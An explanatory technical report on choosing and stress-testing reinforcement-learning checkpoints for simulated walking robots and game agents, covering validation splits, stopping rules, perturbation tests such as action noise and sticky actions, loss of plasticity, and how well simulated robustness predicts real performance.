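# Testing saved reinforcement-learning checkpoints under perturbation: when to stop training, and whether simulated robustness predicts real performance

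## Policies, saved checkpoints and testing under changed conditions

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to act by trial and error. The program tries actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and an optimiser adjusts it to make rewarded behaviour more likely. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning entirely in simulation as a widely used way to make legged robots walk. A simulator can run thousands of copies of a robot at once, and falls cause no physical damage.

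A training run adjusts the controller over thousands of rounds, and the software saves a copy at intervals. At the end, an engineer must choose one copy to run on a real machine. The newest copy is not always the best, so the engineer can test every copy in the simulator under conditions that training did not include, such as a slippery floor or a sideways push.

### A walking robot in a simulator

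For a simulated four-legged robot that has to walk forward in a straight line, the *state* at any instant is the physical description the simulator needs to compute the next instant, including the position and speed of the body and every joint. An *action* is a command to the motors. Frey and colleagues explain that in most walking controllers, this command is a target position for each joint, which a separate motor controller turns into torque. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the robot observes to an action. For walking, it is usually a small neural network with fewer than 10 million adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights.

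The simulator draws a starting pose, such as standing upright with slightly varied joint angles, at random from a *starting-state distribution*. The policy then acts many times a second until the robot falls or time runs out. This run is called a *rollout*. Each step earns a reward, for instance for moving forward quickly and staying upright, and the total over the rollout is the *return*. Researchers usually discount the total by multiplying a reward t steps into the rollout by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1, so that early rewards count for more. The outcome also depends on the *simulator parameters*, which set physical properties such as masses, friction coefficients and motor delays.

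*Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) describes AI agents that set up the training of several simulated robots. The training uses the software library described in *RSL-RL* (Schwarke, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm in robotics that limits how much the policy can change at each update. In each iteration, 4,096 copies of the robot take 24 steps each, at 50 steps per simulated second, and the optimiser updates the policy 20 times on the resulting 98,304 steps. A run of 3,000 iterations contains about 295 million steps, or 68 days of simulated walking. The software saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the policy's current parameters, every 500 iterations, so a full run produces six.

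A usable checkpoint holds more than the weights. The same system rescales each observation by a running mean and standard deviation and stores these statistics with the policy. Without them, the network would receive inputs on the wrong scale. Resuming training also requires the state of the optimiser.

### Expected return under given conditions

A single rollout is a noisy measure of a policy, because the starting pose and other random events differ from run to run. The useful quantity is the average over many rollouts, the *expected return*. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, write it as a function of two arguments, the policy's parameters and the simulator's. With the second argument widened to cover everything about the test, it reads:

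J(π, c) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … + γ^(T−1)·r_(T−1) ]

Here π is the policy, c the conditions, r_t the reward at step t, T the number of steps and E the average over rollouts. The conditions include the starting-state distribution, the simulator parameters, any noise that the tester adds to actions or observations, and any outside forces. The reward function stays the same so that values of J are comparable.

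A *perturbation* is a deliberate change in c while π stays the same. The *nominal conditions*, c₀, are the unperturbed simulator settings. For example, the checkpoint from iteration 2,000 might score 90 under c₀ and 75 on a floor with half the friction, while the checkpoint from iteration 3,000 scores 95 and 50. The last thousand iterations improved the walk on the ordinary floor but made it worse on the slippery one. An engineer who tested only under c₀ would pick the later checkpoint, even though the earlier one is better for a wet corridor.

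In this report, "perturbation" means that the engineer changes the test conditions to ones held out of training. The policy's weights stay exactly as the checkpoint stored them, whereas in some other machine-learning research "perturbation" means adding noise to a network's weights to see how its output changes. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this report's setting zero-shot because the policy gets no extra training in the test environments and no data from them.

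### Training, validation and test conditions

In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, developers have a standard way to decide when to stop training. They set some examples aside as a validation set. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes monitoring the error on this set, stopping training when that error begins to rise, and keeping the parameters that gave the lowest error. Developers then measure how good the chosen model is on a separate test set, because they have already used the validation set to choose it.

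Reinforcement learning often lacked a split between training and testing. Kirk and colleagues point out that its common benchmarks score a policy in the same environment it was trained in. Simulators are part of the reason. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) note that a simulator is a deterministic program whose only noise comes from the random seed, the number that starts its random-number generator. Unless someone alters the simulator, training and test runs can differ only in their seeds.

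A further difficulty with physical machines, according to *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), is that someone who wants to control one particular system has no similar systems on which to try the method first. Castro (2025) observes in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that researchers who compare algorithms on Atari games now tune on one set of games and evaluate on another less often than they used to.

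For the walking robot, the engineer splits conditions where a supervised learner would split examples. The values below are only an illustration.

| Set | Use | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | Train the policy | Flat floor, friction 0.6 to 1.0, no load |
| Validation conditions | Score the checkpoints, in order to stop or to choose | Friction 0.4 to 0.6, or a 2 kg load |
| Test conditions | Score the chosen checkpoint, once | Gentle slope, or sideways pushes |

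*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, makes the same division. Early stopping and the choice of settings belong to validation, and the final evaluation tests a frozen method on unseen seeds, held-out scenarios and stress tests. A new seed alone is a weak test. In the book's example, a network controller tuned on one rush-hour traffic pattern should face different rush-hour patterns in the final evaluation, not just the same pattern with a new seed. Tuning and testing should still use different seeds, as Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) recommend in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, because they found that the best training settings can depend strongly on the seed used for tuning.

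Some projects keep the training, validation and test sets separate. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) trained agents on a very large family of simulated games, divided the held-out games and worlds between validation and test, and rejected any training game or world that matched a held-out one. *EvoPolicyGym* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents revise control policies, uses 16 hidden cases per environment to choose a checkpoint and 32 others to report its score.

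Without the third set, developers can greatly overestimate a model's performance. *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets* (2022) reports a model that beat the best existing ones in unseen validation environments but fell behind them in unseen test environments. The paper hypothesizes, probably correctly, that the developers' choices had come to fit that particular validation set. *WireCraft* (2026), a simulated benchmark for handling cables, selects checkpoints using the evaluation rollouts themselves, and the paper warns that the resulting figures are optimistic. The cause is *selection bias*, in which the highest of several noisy scores tends to be high partly by chance.

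### Training return, robustness score and real performance

Each checkpoint now has three numbers attached to it, and they are easy to confuse.

The *training return* is the average return that the software logs during training. It is not exactly J(π, c₀). In the system with the six checkpoints, the policy explores during training by drawing its actions at random around a preferred value, but afterwards it uses the preferred value itself.

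The *robustness score* summarises J(π, c) over a stated set of perturbed conditions in simulation. The summary may be an average or, more cautiously, the worst case.

*Real performance* is J(π, c_real), where the physical world supplies the conditions. It is the measure that matters most and the hardest to obtain, and sometimes the full reward used in simulation can't be computed on the real robot. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, tested policies on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. They had to drop the reward terms for the pelvis's position and linear velocity because the robot has no sensor to measure these directly.

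The robustness score raises two questions: whether it can show when a further rise in training return has stopped making the policy better outside its training conditions, and whether it predicts real performance. The answers can differ because every perturbed floor comes from the same simulator. A score might identify exactly when a policy begins to specialise in its training floor and still rank the checkpoints wrongly for a real corridor.

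*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of the *sim-to-real gap*: the difference between the simulated and the real environment, and the difference in one policy's performance between them, |J(π, c_sim) − J(π, c_real)|. The environments differ because simulators treat flexible parts as rigid, simplify contact with the ground and usually leave out the drop in battery voltage under load. Muratore and colleagues give the example of friction, which simulators often underestimate, so the motor commands a policy learns in simulation can be too weak to get the real robot moving. A policy can also earn high returns by exploiting simulator errors that allow physically impossible movements. For choosing a checkpoint, the size of the performance gap matters less than whether it is similar across checkpoints. If a simulator overstates every checkpoint's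 return by 20 points, the best checkpoint still ranks first, but the inflated returns would badly mislead an engineer deciding whether the robot is fit to deploy at all.

The usual remedy during training is *domain randomisation*. The optimiser maximises the average of J(π, c) over many simulator settings instead of its value for one, normally with fresh values of mass, friction, delay and so on at the start of each rollout, in the hope that reality will resemble some part of the range. Muratore and colleagues trace the idea back at least to 1995, when Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors. One drawback, which Frey and colleagues describe, is that the policy learns an average solution that suits no particular robot or floor perfectly. Randomisation also changes what counts as a held-out test. If training drew friction values from 0.3 to 1.2, a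 test at 0.5 repeats a training condition, and the training return is an average over many floors. Validation then has to use values outside the training range or vary something that training held fixed.

### Stopping a run and choosing a checkpoint

A *stopping rule* is a criterion, fixed in advance, for ending training. *Checkpoint selection* is the choice of one saved copy for deployment, whether or not training has stopped. The supervised routine combines the two because the same validation curve determines both. The engineer must apply a stopping rule without seeing the rest of the curve, but can select a checkpoint after seeing all of it.

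The difference matters when learning is unstable. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), agents learning to work with a partner often collapsed severely, sometimes for several thousand episodes, and then recovered to a higher level than before. A rule that stopped at the first decline would have missed the recovery. The researchers therefore ended training only when the mean evaluation reward had failed to improve for 5,000 consecutive episodes (50 evaluations). When such a rule ends a run, the best-scoring policy is from 50 evaluations earlier, so someone still has to select it.

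A checkpoint can also be selected without stopping training early. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026), which is not about robots, describes a 125-iteration run that saved a checkpoint every 25 iterations. The researchers chose the checkpoint from iteration 100 because it scored highest on a development set, and they fixed that choice before using the final test data. Many projects neither stop early nor select a checkpoint. The six-checkpoint system, for example, runs up to a set budget and evaluates the policy it has at the end of the last run.

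Khor and Weng show that training reward can leave the choice of checkpoint open for a walking robot. In one of their G1 runs, the reward peaked near iteration 3,000, dipped, recovered, and then stayed within a narrow band until iteration 20,000. Saving every 500 iterations would produce 40 checkpoints from such a run, most with similar training returns. They write that practitioners usually try a few high-reward policies on the robot and keep one that works, which they call cherry-picking. They propose treating the choice as a ranking problem, where the goal is to find a number that an engineer can compute before any real trial and that ranks the policies in the same order as their performance on the robot.

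## Why further training can stop helping outside the training conditions

In the humanoid run that Khor and Weng describe, the later checkpoints differ little in training return. An engineer can also score each checkpoint under held-out conditions. Those scores may rise, level off or fall while training return climbs.

### Three shapes of the held-out curve

Suppose the training return rises from 60 to 90 between two checkpoints. The other numbers in this table are also invented.

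| Held-out curve | Held-out score | Training return minus held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | 50 to 70 | 10 to 20 |
| Flat | 50 to 50 | 10 to 40 |
| Falling | 50 to 35 | 10 to 55 |

The last column is the *generalisation gap*, G. It grows in every row, because between any two checkpoints

ΔG = ΔJ_training − ΔJ_held-out

and so the gap widens whenever the training return rises faster than the held-out score. In the first row, the later checkpoint is 20 points better under conditions it never trained on, and an engineer who stopped because the gap had doubled would lose that improvement. The reason to stop is a held-out curve that has gone flat or begun to fall, whatever the size of the gap.

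*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) gives real examples of the first two shapes. Procgen is a set of video games with randomly generated levels. Keshari trained agents with PPO on 200 levels of each game and tested them on 100 others. In the game starpilot, the gap between training and held-out return was indistinguishable from zero after 8 million steps, and held-out return was 18.4. After 25 million steps the gap had grown to 2.1, but held-out return had risen to about 27.9. In heist, training return rose from 4.4 to 6.9 while held-out return stayed at about 3. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, which changed the number and size of the updates, so the shorter and longer runs are not strictly two points on one training curve.

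Heist also shows why a flat curve needs a reference point. The game gives a reward of 10 for a completed level and nothing otherwise, so an average return of 3 means the agent completed about 30% of the new levels. An agent pressing buttons at random did slightly better, scoring 3.15.

A gap between scores in training and scores in new conditions can still be a reason to change something other than the length of training. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026), most agents trained on 200 Procgen levels reached about 0.9 of the best possible score on those levels but scored lower on new ones. For one network design, the paper reports that sharper input images cut the gap from about 0.3 to 0.23, mainly by raising the score on new levels.

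Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) followed a simulated two-legged walker through training in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Its training return and its score under disturbed conditions rose together at first, but the score under disturbed conditions then fell as training continued.

One low score does not establish a decline. *Let's Play Again* (Clary, Foley and colleagues, 2019) ran trained Atari agents through 100 games each. Scores in Breakout covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level. In Q*bert, one algorithm's scores had two peaks, and the average fell between them, where there were few scores. Scores also depend on how the agent picks its actions. In the Procgen game miner, Keshari's agents scored 5.9 on new levels when they drew actions at random from the policy's probabilities, and 0.6 when they always took the most probable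 action. Random play scored 1.2. If the test software switched from the first method to the second partway through a run, the curve would show a collapse even if the policy had not become worse.

### Telling the causes apart

Three common causes of a flat or falling curve affect the scores differently. To tell them apart, the engineer needs to score each checkpoint under the training conditions, from new starting states or levels in the same simulator, and under altered physics.

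| Cause | Training conditions | New starts or levels | Altered physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised starts or levels | Rising | Flat or falling | Usually flat or falling |
| Exploited simulator errors | Rising | Rising | Flat or falling |
| Unstable optimisation | Flat or falling | Flat or falling | Flat or falling |

More than one of these causes can be present in a real run, so the table is a starting point for diagnosis. A second check is to remove the suspected cause and train again.

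### Memorised starts and levels

A robot that always starts in the same pose can earn a high return by learning one sequence of movements that works from there. Zhang and colleagues measured how much variety in starting states prevents this. They trained policies on starting states generated from 1 to 100 random seeds, then scored every policy on 100 other seeds, averaging over five runs.

Two of the tasks were tested with both numerical and image inputs. In Acrobot, where a two-link pendulum has to swing its tip above a certain height, the policy overfitted when trained on few seeds, whether it received six numbers describing the joints or images of the screen. Around ten seeds were enough to fix this. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the policy clearly overfitted with images but not with four numbers. This is probably because an image contains many more details that can identify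 a particular start, although the experiment did not isolate the reason. The problem was larger with natural images. In a task where the agent uncovers a hidden picture piece by piece and then classifies it, a gap between training and test performance remained even with 10,000 training pictures.

More complicated tasks needed more training seeds. An arm that reaches for a target generalised well, and an arm that throws a ball into a box did so with about five or more seeds. When the researchers added four more boxes and gave the policy the target box as an input, a generalisation gap remained even at 100 seeds. With a single seed, the policy in this task first learned something simple that helped slightly on new seeds, then fitted itself to its one training case and got worse on the others.

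Zhang and colleagues also tested for memorisation directly by corrupting the reward. They divided the states into three regions and multiplied the reward in some of them by a random number between −1 and 1. CartPole policies trained on one seed learned the false rewards. Those trained on 100 seeds mostly learned the true task, until the false rewards covered all three regions.

Training from varied starts gave much less protection against other kinds of disturbance. On the throwing task, where scores are negative and closer to zero is better, policies scored −99 with one training seed and −50 with a hundred. Adding noise with a variance of 0.2 to the observations lowered the hundred-seed policies' score to −94 and the five-seed policies' score from −52 to −106. Training had included many target positions but no sensor noise.

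Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, repeated the basic result with far more levels. They trained Super Mario agents on 100 to 50,000 generated levels and tested them on 1,000 new ones, counting a level as won if any of ten attempts succeeded. Agents rewarded only for finishing won 9% of new levels after training on 100 levels and 65% after training on 50,000. Agents also rewarded for collecting coins and power-ups went from 20% to 86%.

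The exception was an agent rewarded for defeating enemies. It won 82% of new levels after training on 10,000 levels, but only 68% after training on 50,000. Every agent trained for the same number of steps, so agents with more levels visited each one less often. Arimura and colleagues suggest that this riskier style of play may need more practice to stabilise. If so, the 50,000-level run needed more training steps, even though it scored lower on new levels than the 10,000-level run.

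The same pattern appears in continuous control when the training conditions are different robot bodies. *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025) compares controllers trained on 25, 50, 75 and 100 simulated robots. Controllers trained on more robots performed better on unseen robots, and on sloping ground, adding training robots improved performance faster for one network design than for another.

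### Errors and artefacts of the simulator

A policy that depends on an error in the simulator can still do well from every new start, because new seeds leave the physics unchanged. A score that keeps rising on new starts but falls when the tester changes the physics is a sign of this dependence.

Zhao and colleagues tested for this kind of dependence on five simulated tasks, including a walker, a one-legged hopper and a running "cheetah". They trained policies in the standard simulator, then altered masses, friction, gravity and wind, or added noise to observations, actions or the physics itself. They trained 12 policies with different seeds for each setting and gave each policy 20 test rollouts. Because nobody knows how strong the disturbances in a real deployment will be, they added up the return over a series of increasing strengths σ₁ to σ_N, spaced Δσ apart:

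robustness score = Δσ · [J(π, σ₁) + J(π, σ₂) + … + J(π, σ_N)]

This is roughly the area under the curve of return against perturbation strength. The walker's return dropped quickly as its mass changed and more slowly as the wind changed.

To test whether training return is a good guide to which method to use, they then calculated the correlation between training return and robustness score across seven variants of PPO, for each of the five tasks under each of four kinds of disturbance. Eighteen of the 20 correlations were negative, and the strongest was −0.95, for the cheetah under observation noise. Someone who picked the variant with the highest training return would often have picked one of the least robust.

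The individual correlations are weaker evidence than the overall pattern. With only seven points, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and only three of the 20 do. The seven points also represent different training methods, so the correlations do not show that later checkpoints of a single run are less robust. The evidence for that is the walker's falling curve, from one algorithm on one task.

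Training return is especially misleading when comparing runs trained under different conditions. Zhao and colleagues trained some walkers with observation noise and others without it. The noise-trained walkers had a training return of 1,424, and the others had 3,129. When both groups were tested with the amount of noise used in training, the noise-trained walkers scored higher, 3,036 to 2,522. When tested without noise, the two groups scored almost the same.

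Altering masses and friction can detect a policy that relies on one exact setting, but it misses errors that the simulator makes at every setting. For example, if the simulator lets feet sink into the floor at every value of friction, a policy that exploits this will pass the test. A *sim-to-sim test*, which runs the policy in a different simulator, is more likely to catch it, provided the second simulator does not share the error.

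Training can go wrong because of a simulated task's rules as well as its physics. Walking tasks commonly end after 1,000 steps, so training does not penalize a gait that would cause a fall at step 1,500. Gábrisch and Megyeri (2025), in *Learning to Run a Marathon*, studied this with three simulated bodies whose reward combined forward speed with a fixed bonus for staying healthy. They trained ten policies for each setting, saved 20 checkpoints from each run, and let every checkpoint run beyond the usual limit. They measured both speed and the distance covered before a fall.

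The table gives the median distance for policies trained with the standard limit. TRPO is a predecessor of PPO, and SPPO is a PPO variant designed to be more robust. SPPO-SGLD also trains against adversarial disturbances.

| Algorithm and body | Last checkpoint | Checkpoint with the longest distance |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, hopper | 2,861 | 3,207 |
| TRPO, two-legged walker | 6,856 | 7,823 |
| TRPO, humanoid | 14,212 | 14,212 |
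| SPPO, hopper | 2,567 | 5,630 |
| SPPO-SGLD, hopper | 3,021 | 4,396 |

The last checkpoint was often not the best, though the two had equal medians for the TRPO humanoid. The fastest checkpoint was a poor choice for distance. With SPPO, it covered 1,879 before falling, a third as far as the best checkpoint for distance. Gábrisch and Megyeri conclude that the policies gained speed by becoming less stable.

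Some of the improvement in the right-hand column is selection bias, because the figures come from the same evaluations used to select the checkpoints. TRPO checkpoints had only ten test seeds each, so their gains of 12 to 14% on the hopper and walker could be largely chance. SPPO checkpoints had 100 seeds each, so chance is unlikely to explain a doubling.

### Unstable optimisation and lost plasticity

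Sometimes the policy gets worse, or stops improving, even under its training conditions. The cause is then a problem with the updates or the network rather than overfitting, because an overfitted policy still does well under the conditions it trained on.

One possibility is that the updates are too large for the amount of data behind them. A small example shows why this creates a plateau. Suppose an optimiser is trying to minimise x², whose slope is 2x, but each measurement of the slope includes random noise with variance s². With step size η, the average squared distance from the best answer settles at

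η·s² / (4(1 − η))

and stays there however long the run continues. Taking smaller steps reduces this distance, and so does averaging more data to reduce s².

Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, found the same behaviour in PPO. On a walking task with 512 different bodies, training was still making large updates to stalled policies without improving them. When the researchers resumed training from plateau checkpoints with smaller updates, performance began improving at once and eventually matched that of runs that had used small updates throughout. When they made the updates larger, performance dropped.

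Beukman and colleagues also ran the longest training runs of any study discussed here, on Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics world with randomly generated tasks. With the standard settings, performance levelled off in fewer than 10 billion steps and later declined. With more than a million parallel environments, 512 times the usual number, it kept improving up to a trillion steps. An early plateau therefore need not be permanent. However, they scored the agents on a fixed sample of tasks from the training distribution, so the result does not show how the agents would cope with physics outside the training range.

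Another possibility is *loss of plasticity*, a decline in a network's ability to learn. *AltNet* (2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity if further training cannot improve it as effectively as it would a newly initialised network. This loss limits what more training can achieve but does not harm checkpoints that are already saved.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measure plasticity by giving the network a small artificial task in the middle of a run. The target for each input is the network's current output plus a random offset. After a fixed number of training steps, they calculate

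plasticity = (error before − error after) / error before

A value near 1 means that the network removed almost all of the error, and a value near 0 means that it barely learned.

They applied this to soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains a second network, the critic, to estimate future return. When a four-legged robot had to run, most runs that failed to beat random behaviour had a severe loss of plasticity in the critic, and observation noise made this outcome more common. On an easier two-legged task, noise helped critics keep more plasticity. The loss was greatest early in training, so a policy's training can be impaired long before its learning curve flattens.

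The critic can also fail suddenly. Under the strongest observation noise, the largest return it predicted for the four-legged robot grew enormously, and training did not recover. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that loss of plasticity alone usually caused a more gradual decline. Engineers can distinguish the two problems by logging the critic's largest predicted return.

In PPO, plasticity seems to depend heavily on how widely the policy varies its actions during training. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) considers a policy that draws each action from a normal distribution whose standard deviation, σ, shrinks as training makes the policy more certain. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, as σ shrinks the gradient grows at least in proportion to 1/σ and the curvature of the objective in proportion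 to 1/σ². Gradient descent becomes unstable once the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, so a learning rate that was safe early in the run can be too high later.

They tested this on Slippery Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose floor changes friction every 2 million steps, using 100 seeds. Standard PPO eventually collapsed, as Dohare and colleagues had reported in 2024, and σ collapsed with it. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to σ² prevented the collapse, but the reward plateaued at just over 2,000, while other methods reached about 4,000. When the researchers instead made σ follow the values recorded in one of the successful runs, standard PPO did about as well as that run. The σ schedule let the policy keep adapting to changes in friction, which lowering the learning rate alone did not.

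Grieco and colleagues also locked one joint of a simulated robot arm after training and then trained the policy further. Policies whose σ they had reset to its starting value learned to work without the joint within 100 iterations, much sooner than the others. The researchers also tested one policy from each method on a physical arm with 50 target positions, and the policy with the reset scored highest. Unlike a robustness score, which measures how a frozen checkpoint performs on a changed task, this experiment measures how well a policy can learn one.

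### What a stopping rule can do about each cause

When a policy has begun to memorise its training starts or levels, a stopping rule that tests it on new ones can end training near peak performance and keep a checkpoint saved before performance declines. The height of that peak depends on the training set. Neither of Keshari's two training lengths produced a heist agent that beat random play on new levels, so stopping at the shorter one would only have saved computing time.

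When a policy exploits a simulator error, a stopping rule helps only if the validation conditions change that error. If they contain the same error, the held-out score keeps rising and the rule never triggers.

If a run is unstable, the engineer should still keep the best checkpoint, but ending the run for good may be a mistake. Beukman and colleagues restarted learning after a plateau by making the updates smaller, and a network that has lost plasticity may recover after a partial reset. A decline on the held-out curve is therefore a reason to check the training return, update size and the critic's estimates before deciding whether to stop.

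Choosing when to stop training cannot make up for variety that training lacked. Adding variety does not always help either. Zhao and colleagues trained walkers on randomly varied physics and found no clear benefit when testing them on new physics. But where training lacks something important, adding it can improve results far more than choosing the right checkpoint. Gábrisch and Megyeri modified TRPO training to double the episode limit each time most rollouts reached it, up to 4,000 steps, using about the same amount of computation. Picking the best of 20 checkpoints trained with the standard limit raised the hopper's median distance from 2,861 to 3,207, while the last checkpoint trained with the growing limit reached 13,370.

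## The perturbations: action noise, starting states, physics and external forces

Whether a held-out curve turns down depends on what the tester changes. At each step of a rollout, sensors turn the state into an observation, the policy turns the observation into an action, the motors carry out the action, and physics produces the next state. The tester can interfere at any point in this loop:

o_t = s_t + sensor error

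a_t = π(o_t)

u_t = a_t + actuation error

s_(t+1) = f(s_t, u_t; masses, friction, outside forces)

The tester can also change the starting state, s₀.

The effect of an error depends on how often it changes as well as on its size. Zhao and colleagues distinguish noise that the simulator redraws at every step from a shift that it draws once and holds for the whole rollout. A joint sensor's errors partly cancel if they are random and redrawn at each step, but not if the sensor always reads two degrees too high. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library and benchmark with 273 perturbation settings, therefore records how often each perturbation is redrawn, along with its size, the quantity it affects and the random seed.

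### Action noise

A simple test adds a random error to every action. If legal commands run from −1 to 1, the simulator executes

u_t = clip(a_t + ε_t, −1, 1)

where ε_t comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and "clip" moves any illegal value to the nearest legal one. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this procedure on policies saved after a million training steps. Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.1 on a simulated one-legged hopper. *RobustVLA* (2025) uses 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on a vision-language-action model, a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs actions.

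The test exposes policies that succeed only if every command is exact. Clipping makes the test easier for policies that often drive their motors at full power than for those that stay in the middle of the range. When a policy commands the maximum, 1, half of the random errors would push the command above the limit, so clipping removes them.

Independent noise also misses persistent faults, such as a worn motor that always pulls to one side. A heavy body smooths out errors that change sign many times a second. To test for slower errors, the tester can make each one depend on the last:

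ε_t = ρ·ε_(t−1) + σ·√(1 − ρ²)·z_t

where z_t is a fresh standard normal number and ρ lies between 0 and 1. The standard deviation at any one step is σ whatever the value of ρ. But the errors accumulate differently: over many steps, their sum is typically √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) times as large as with independent noise. With ρ = 0.9, it is 4.4 times as large. At the extreme, the error is constant, and Chen and colleagues include a test that adds 0.05 to every motor command.

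In *random action replacement*, the simulator has a small probability of executing a random action instead of the one the policy chose. This method suits tasks with a short list of possible actions, such as the buttons in a video game. It is a harsher test than adding a small error to the action because the random action may be the opposite of the intended one.

### A path beside a cliff

Suppose a simulated robot earns 100 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. One route runs along the edge of a cliff and takes 10 steps. Another stays far from the edge and takes 20. Without perturbations, the robot scores 90 on the edge route and 80 on the safe route.

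If every step now has a 5% chance of a slip, which is fatal beside the cliff and harmless elsewhere, the robot survives the edge route with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. Some rollouts end early, so the robot takes about 8 steps on average. Its expected return is roughly 60 − 8 = 52, while the safe route still returns 80.

An early checkpoint might take the safe route, and further training without slips would then move the policy to the edge. Its nominal return would rise by 10 points, but its score with slips would fall by 28.

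Which route is better depends on the slip rate. The two are equally good at about 1.1%, and the edge route is clearly better at 0.1%, or one slip per thousand steps. A tester who chooses 5% assumes something about how often the real machine slips. Experiments on hardware are needed to check how well such simulated disturbances match real ones.

### Noise that the policy has already met

Exploration during training already exposes a policy to action noise. Testers usually switch off PPO's exploration during evaluation, so adding Gaussian noise with the training standard deviation only restores the training conditions and is not a held-out test.

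Training may also already include random replacement of actions. Deep Q-networks (DQN), an algorithm that learns Atari games from the screen, explores by replacing some of its actions with random ones. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018), a software framework for such agents, lists a training rate of 10% in the original DQN settings and 1% in its own. For an agent trained with Dopamine's settings, a test with 1% random actions is no noisier than training.

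PPO's exploration noise often shrinks during training, as in the experiments by Grieco and colleagues, which complicates comparisons between checkpoints. An early checkpoint may have recently trained with noise as large as a test's σ = 0.2, while a late checkpoint may not have trained with that much noise for thousands of iterations. Part of the early checkpoint's advantage in the test would then come from recent practice.

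Zhao and colleagues measured how much training with action noise helps. They trained some simulated two-legged walkers with extra action noise of strength 0.2 and others without it, then tested both groups at three noise strengths.

| Action noise in the test | Trained without extra noise | Trained with noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,679 | 3,597 |
| 0.2 | 2,096 | 3,044 |
| 0.4 | 920 | 1,952 |

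The benefit extended to noise twice as strong as in training. Noise stronger than in training is a held-out test, but it is closely related to what the policy practised. Errors that persist over time, or a different fault such as a delay, are a more independent test.

### Sticky actions and the Atari comparison

The original Atari console had no source of random numbers, so its games always start in the same state and respond to the same actions in the same way. An agent can therefore score well by memorising a sequence of button presses. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* with an algorithm called the Brute. It stores every sequence it has tried in a tree and follows the best one so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better sequence.

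To defeat memorisation, they proposed *sticky actions*. With probability ς, the game repeats the action it executed last instead of the one the agent has just chosen:

u_t = a_t with probability 1 − ς

u_t = u_(t−1) with probability ς

They recommend ς = 0.25. If the agent keeps choosing the same new action, the action starts exactly k steps late with probability ς^k·(1 − ς). At ς = 0.25, it starts immediately 75% of the time, one step late 19% of the time, and a third of a step late on average.

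Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN and with Sarsa(λ), an older learning method that they combined with hand-designed image features. Each agent played 50 million frames, and the scores are averages over the last 100 games.

| Game | Brute, normal → sticky | Sarsa(λ), normal → sticky | DQN, normal → sticky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
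| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost between 62% and all of its score, while Sarsa(λ) lost at most 19% and DQN at most 11%. In Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored highest in the normal game and lowest with sticky actions.

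The agents in this experiment also trained with sticky actions. The table therefore shows which algorithm needs a deterministic game, but not how much a frozen checkpoint's score drops when sticky actions are first introduced. An earlier experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, comes closer to measuring that drop. An agent that had memorised its actions did much worse under several mild kinds of randomness. A version trained with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but was more robust when conditions varied.

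Machado and colleagues also compared sticky actions with other ways of adding variation, but mainly by argument. They did not run every method on the same agents.

| Method | What changes | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random no-ops | The game begins with 0 to k "do nothing" actions | The agent keeps full control | The game is deterministic afterwards, and some games, such as Freeway, are unaffected |
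| Human starts | The game begins from a state that a human player reached | The agent faces very different situations | The game is deterministic afterwards, and scores from different starts are not comparable |
| Random frame skips | Each action lasts a random number of frames | Only the timing changes | The agent cannot react until the action ends, although every action starts at once |
| Random replacement | A random action sometimes replaces the chosen one | It matches a common form of exploration | One random move can be fatal |
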